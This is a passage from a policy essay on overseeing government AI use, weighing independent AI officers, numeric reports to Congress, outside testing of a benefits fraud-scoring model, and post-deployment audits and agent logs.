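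Supporters of independent officers tend to overlook the democratic part of the argument for presidential control. Voters who elect a president to reduce benefit fraud can't vote out an AI officer who blocks every tool for doing it. Congress could partly address this concern by requiring Senate confirmation, which the Congressional Research Service lists as an option for inferior officers. That would give elected senators a say in who holds the post, though slow confirmations would probably leave even more agencies with acting AI officers.

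### Direct reports to Congress

The privacy officer at Homeland Security must also by law report to Congress without edits by the department, although the executive branch claims that the President can order changes. The *Slaughter* ruling dealt with the removal of officials and did not endorse that claim, but government lawyers will probably cite its reasoning about a unified executive in any future dispute.

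Congress could make a report harder to soften by requiring numbers. In the fraud example, the AI officer would have to state how many recipients lost payments, how many got them back, and how many requests for waivers or pilots the officer refused. The secretary's staff could soften a paragraph about "concerns with accuracy" without technically lying, but if they changed 4,000 wrongful suspensions to 400, an auditor could expose the falsehood.

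Such a report might take a few weeks of staff time if the department already collected the figures. The larger drawback is lost trust, because a program manager who expects a failed test to appear in a report to Congress may run the test without telling the AI officer, or not run it at all. Figures on deployed systems are less likely to damage trust than accounts of private advice, so the report should leave out early conversations.

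The House Small Business Committee has chosen a version that avoids the constitutional argument. In May 2026 it unanimously approved a bill requiring the Small Business Administration to report to Congress every year on its use of AI, including the risks, FedScoop reports. The agency would be responsible for the report, so Congress would get the administrator's account even if the AI officer disagreed with it. This would still be an improvement, because the agency published no AI inventory for four years.

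### Outside testing

Financial officers have outside auditors, and inspectors general rate every agency's information security each year. A similar outside check on AI could begin before a system is deployed. Testers from outside the benefits department would choose the test claims, keep them from the vendor and score the system's results. They would return each year to test the current version and to review a sample of real benefit suspensions from scratch.

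This proposal would have made the most difference in the fraud example, because it is the only one of the five that would directly produce the error rate. The other four would give the AI officer more power to act on evidence or publicize it, but the officer would first have to get the evidence.

It would also be the hardest to staff. If a claims specialist needs four hours to decide a case again, 500 cases for a single system would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. Inspectors general would have to find model testers in the same job market where agencies have failed to find enough. They would also depend on the department for the claims data and for specialists who know what the right decision was.

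Common standards would reduce the work. Lieu's bill would have NIST write standards for testing the AI that agencies buy, starting within 90 days of finishing a study. But the study has no deadline and depends on funding from Congress, so the standards could be years away.

Outside testing also makes it easier to shift blame. An anti-fraud manager whose scoring model passed in March could answer every complaint in October by pointing to the certificate, even if the vendor had replaced the model in June. Companies have long used clean audits this way. Testers could limit the problem by stating which version they tested, on which kinds of claims, and how long the result holds. The manager should still have to sign for the decision to use the model.

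### Leaving responsibility with program managers

There is a reasonable case against adding any of these powers. The anti-fraud manager understands disability claims, controls the project and can fix it. If a second official must also sign, each may assume that the other has read the test results, and after a failure it is unclear who is at fault. On this view, Congress should hold the manager responsible and let inspectors general and GAO check the results afterward. M-25-21 already moves partway toward this by having agencies assign risk acceptance to the lowest appropriate level.

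Auditing AI systems after deployment has advantages. Auditors can study how a system affected actual people, which no test before deployment can fully predict. They don't need the program office's goodwill to stay informed about its projects, and they have no adoption targets to meet. For a tool that drafts meeting notes or searches old documents, audits are probably all the oversight an agency needs. The AI officer could then spend more time on the few systems that can seriously hurt someone.

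The weakness of relying on audits is that they can come years after a problem starts. GAO published its report on the Small Business Administration's missing inventories in May 2026, five years after the first gap. If the benefits department pays 2 million people, one in 1,000 has a rare condition, and the score wrongly flags a fifth of that group, about 400 people could lose their payments before an auditor arrives. The department could repay them later, but some might already have been evicted.

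An auditor who checked a random sample might also miss the pattern. If the score had led to 50,000 suspensions in all, a sample of 500 would include about four of those 400 people, probably too few to stand out from ordinary errors.

Later checks also depend on what records the manager keeps. An auditor in 2028 would need to know which version of the model scored a claimant in 2026, what the score was and why the caseworker agreed with it. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), a September 2026 House bill would have NIST write standards for tamper-proof logs of AI agents' actions and for continuous inventories of the agents in use. The federal cybersecurity agency would work to make sure that civilian agencies apply the standards. A fraud score that only gives a caseworker a number would probably not count as an agent, so its manager could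 still choose not to keep such a log.
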